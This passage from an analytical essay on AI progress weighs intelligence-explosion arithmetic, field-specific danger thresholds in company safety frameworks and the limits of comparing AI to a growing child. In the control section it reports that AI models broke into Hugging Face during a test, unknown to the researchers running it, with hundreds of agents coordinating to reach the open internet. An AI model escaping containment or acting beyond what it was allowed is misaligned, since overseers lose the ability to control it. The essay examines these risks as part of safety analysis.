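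Aschenbrenner's target is still some way off. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028, half a year after his deadline, according to the working paper. Others expect it sooner. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November 2026 update by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

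Even if AI does the work of AI researchers by the end of 2027, as Aschenbrenner predicted, this won't show that his school stages are evenly spaced. Companies have put great effort into the programming and mathematics that an AI researcher needs, so a model could do that job and still miscount the eggs in a picture.

### Whether an explosion needs one scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that an exponential curve needs a fixed scale also applies to Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines.

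But an explosion could begin with skill at AI research alone, and some of the results of that research do have units. For example, researchers can measure how much computation it takes to train a model that reaches a given score. Suppose they need 12 months to halve that amount, and the improved AI then helps them to halve it again in 9 months. If every halving takes three quarters as long as the one before, the total time never exceeds 48 months:

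12 + 9 + 6.75 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48

In practice, something would stop the process before infinitely many halvings. If each halving instead took a third longer than the last, progress would slow even with AI's help. Both calculations use only months and amounts of computation, so an explosion of this kind does not require a scale of intelligence.

Uneven abilities could still limit how much AI speeds up research. Research includes choosing a question, writing code, running experiments and finding out why they failed. If AI did 26% of this work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast, and any further acceleration would depend on the remaining tenth of the work.

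Experiments also need chips, which AI researchers cannot produce just by thinking faster. *My AI Opinions* says nobody knows what happens to progress when research talent far exceeds computing power. Progress could stall or become extremely fast.

The assumption of a single scale matters more for forecasts of what would come next. If one underlying capacity determines performance at most tasks, AI that improves itself will soon also be better at surgery, diplomacy and car repair. If the abilities are largely separate, people or AI will have to find data and training methods for each of them. Metaculus forecasters expect about 28 months between a weakly general system and the first superintelligent one, but the middle half of their range runs from 8 months to almost 10 years.

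### Thresholds by field

Reaching human level overall is a poor trigger for safety measures because a system can be dangerous in one field while weak in others. Suppose a model scores 100 in cybersecurity and 40 in each of nine other fields. Its average is 46, so a rule that takes effect at an average of 60 would not apply to it, even if it were the best hacker in the world. Schneider's savant systems raise the same concern.

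AI companies therefore set separate thresholds for different fields. OpenAI's framework covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. In September 2026 the company placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, its highest level, for cybersecurity. In the framework's 2025 version, that level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Astra still got most of Su and colleagues' counting questions wrong.

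Anthropic goes further and sets separate thresholds within a single field. It judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had passed its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons. These thresholds depend on how much the model helps someone who wants to cause harm. A model that knows less than an expert could still supply the one step that an amateur lacks, so even a warning set at "human level in biology" could come too late.

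This approach also avoids most of the problem with units, because testers only have to decide whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, not how much better it has become. They still have to choose the tests and the harness, which is the software around the model. A poor harness could make a dangerous model look safe, much as ARC Prize's standard harness hid some of what Astra could do.

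Separate thresholds also leave gaps. Nobody can set a threshold for a danger they haven't thought of, and a model could combine moderate skill at hacking with moderate skill at persuasion to do something that neither test covers. An overall index is a useful warning here. Models' scores tend to rise together, so a large jump in the index is a good reason to repeat the tests in every field.

### What the image of a child suggests about control

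Parents can control a toddler because they are stronger, know more and plan better. As the child grows up, the parents lose these advantages gradually and can see it happening. Someone who thinks of AI as a child may therefore expect to stay in control as long as the AI still makes childish mistakes.

Little evidence supports this. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and that the researchers running the test hadn't known. Hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to get access to the open internet, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Models of that generation still failed at picture puzzles that young children can do.

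The comparison with a growing child is more useful as a guide to teaching. Askell's case for teaching values early holds whether or not a model develops like a child. Developers have an easier task than parents in one respect, because they can test thousands of copies of a model, discard a version that turned out badly and start again. But they have to repeat the teaching for each new network they train, and the comparison gives no reason to think the lessons will last as the model becomes more capable.

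The comparison with a growing child is most misleading about time. The parents of a six-year-old know they have about ten years before the child is sixteen. AI developers have no such timetable, as the rapid progress on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 2033. In October, it was November 2030.

Chess programs did not level off near the human level. They have continued to improve since Deep Blue, and the best ones no longer lose to people. Comparing AI with a growing child may also encourage people to expect AI to level off near the human level, because children stop growing up when they reach adulthood.
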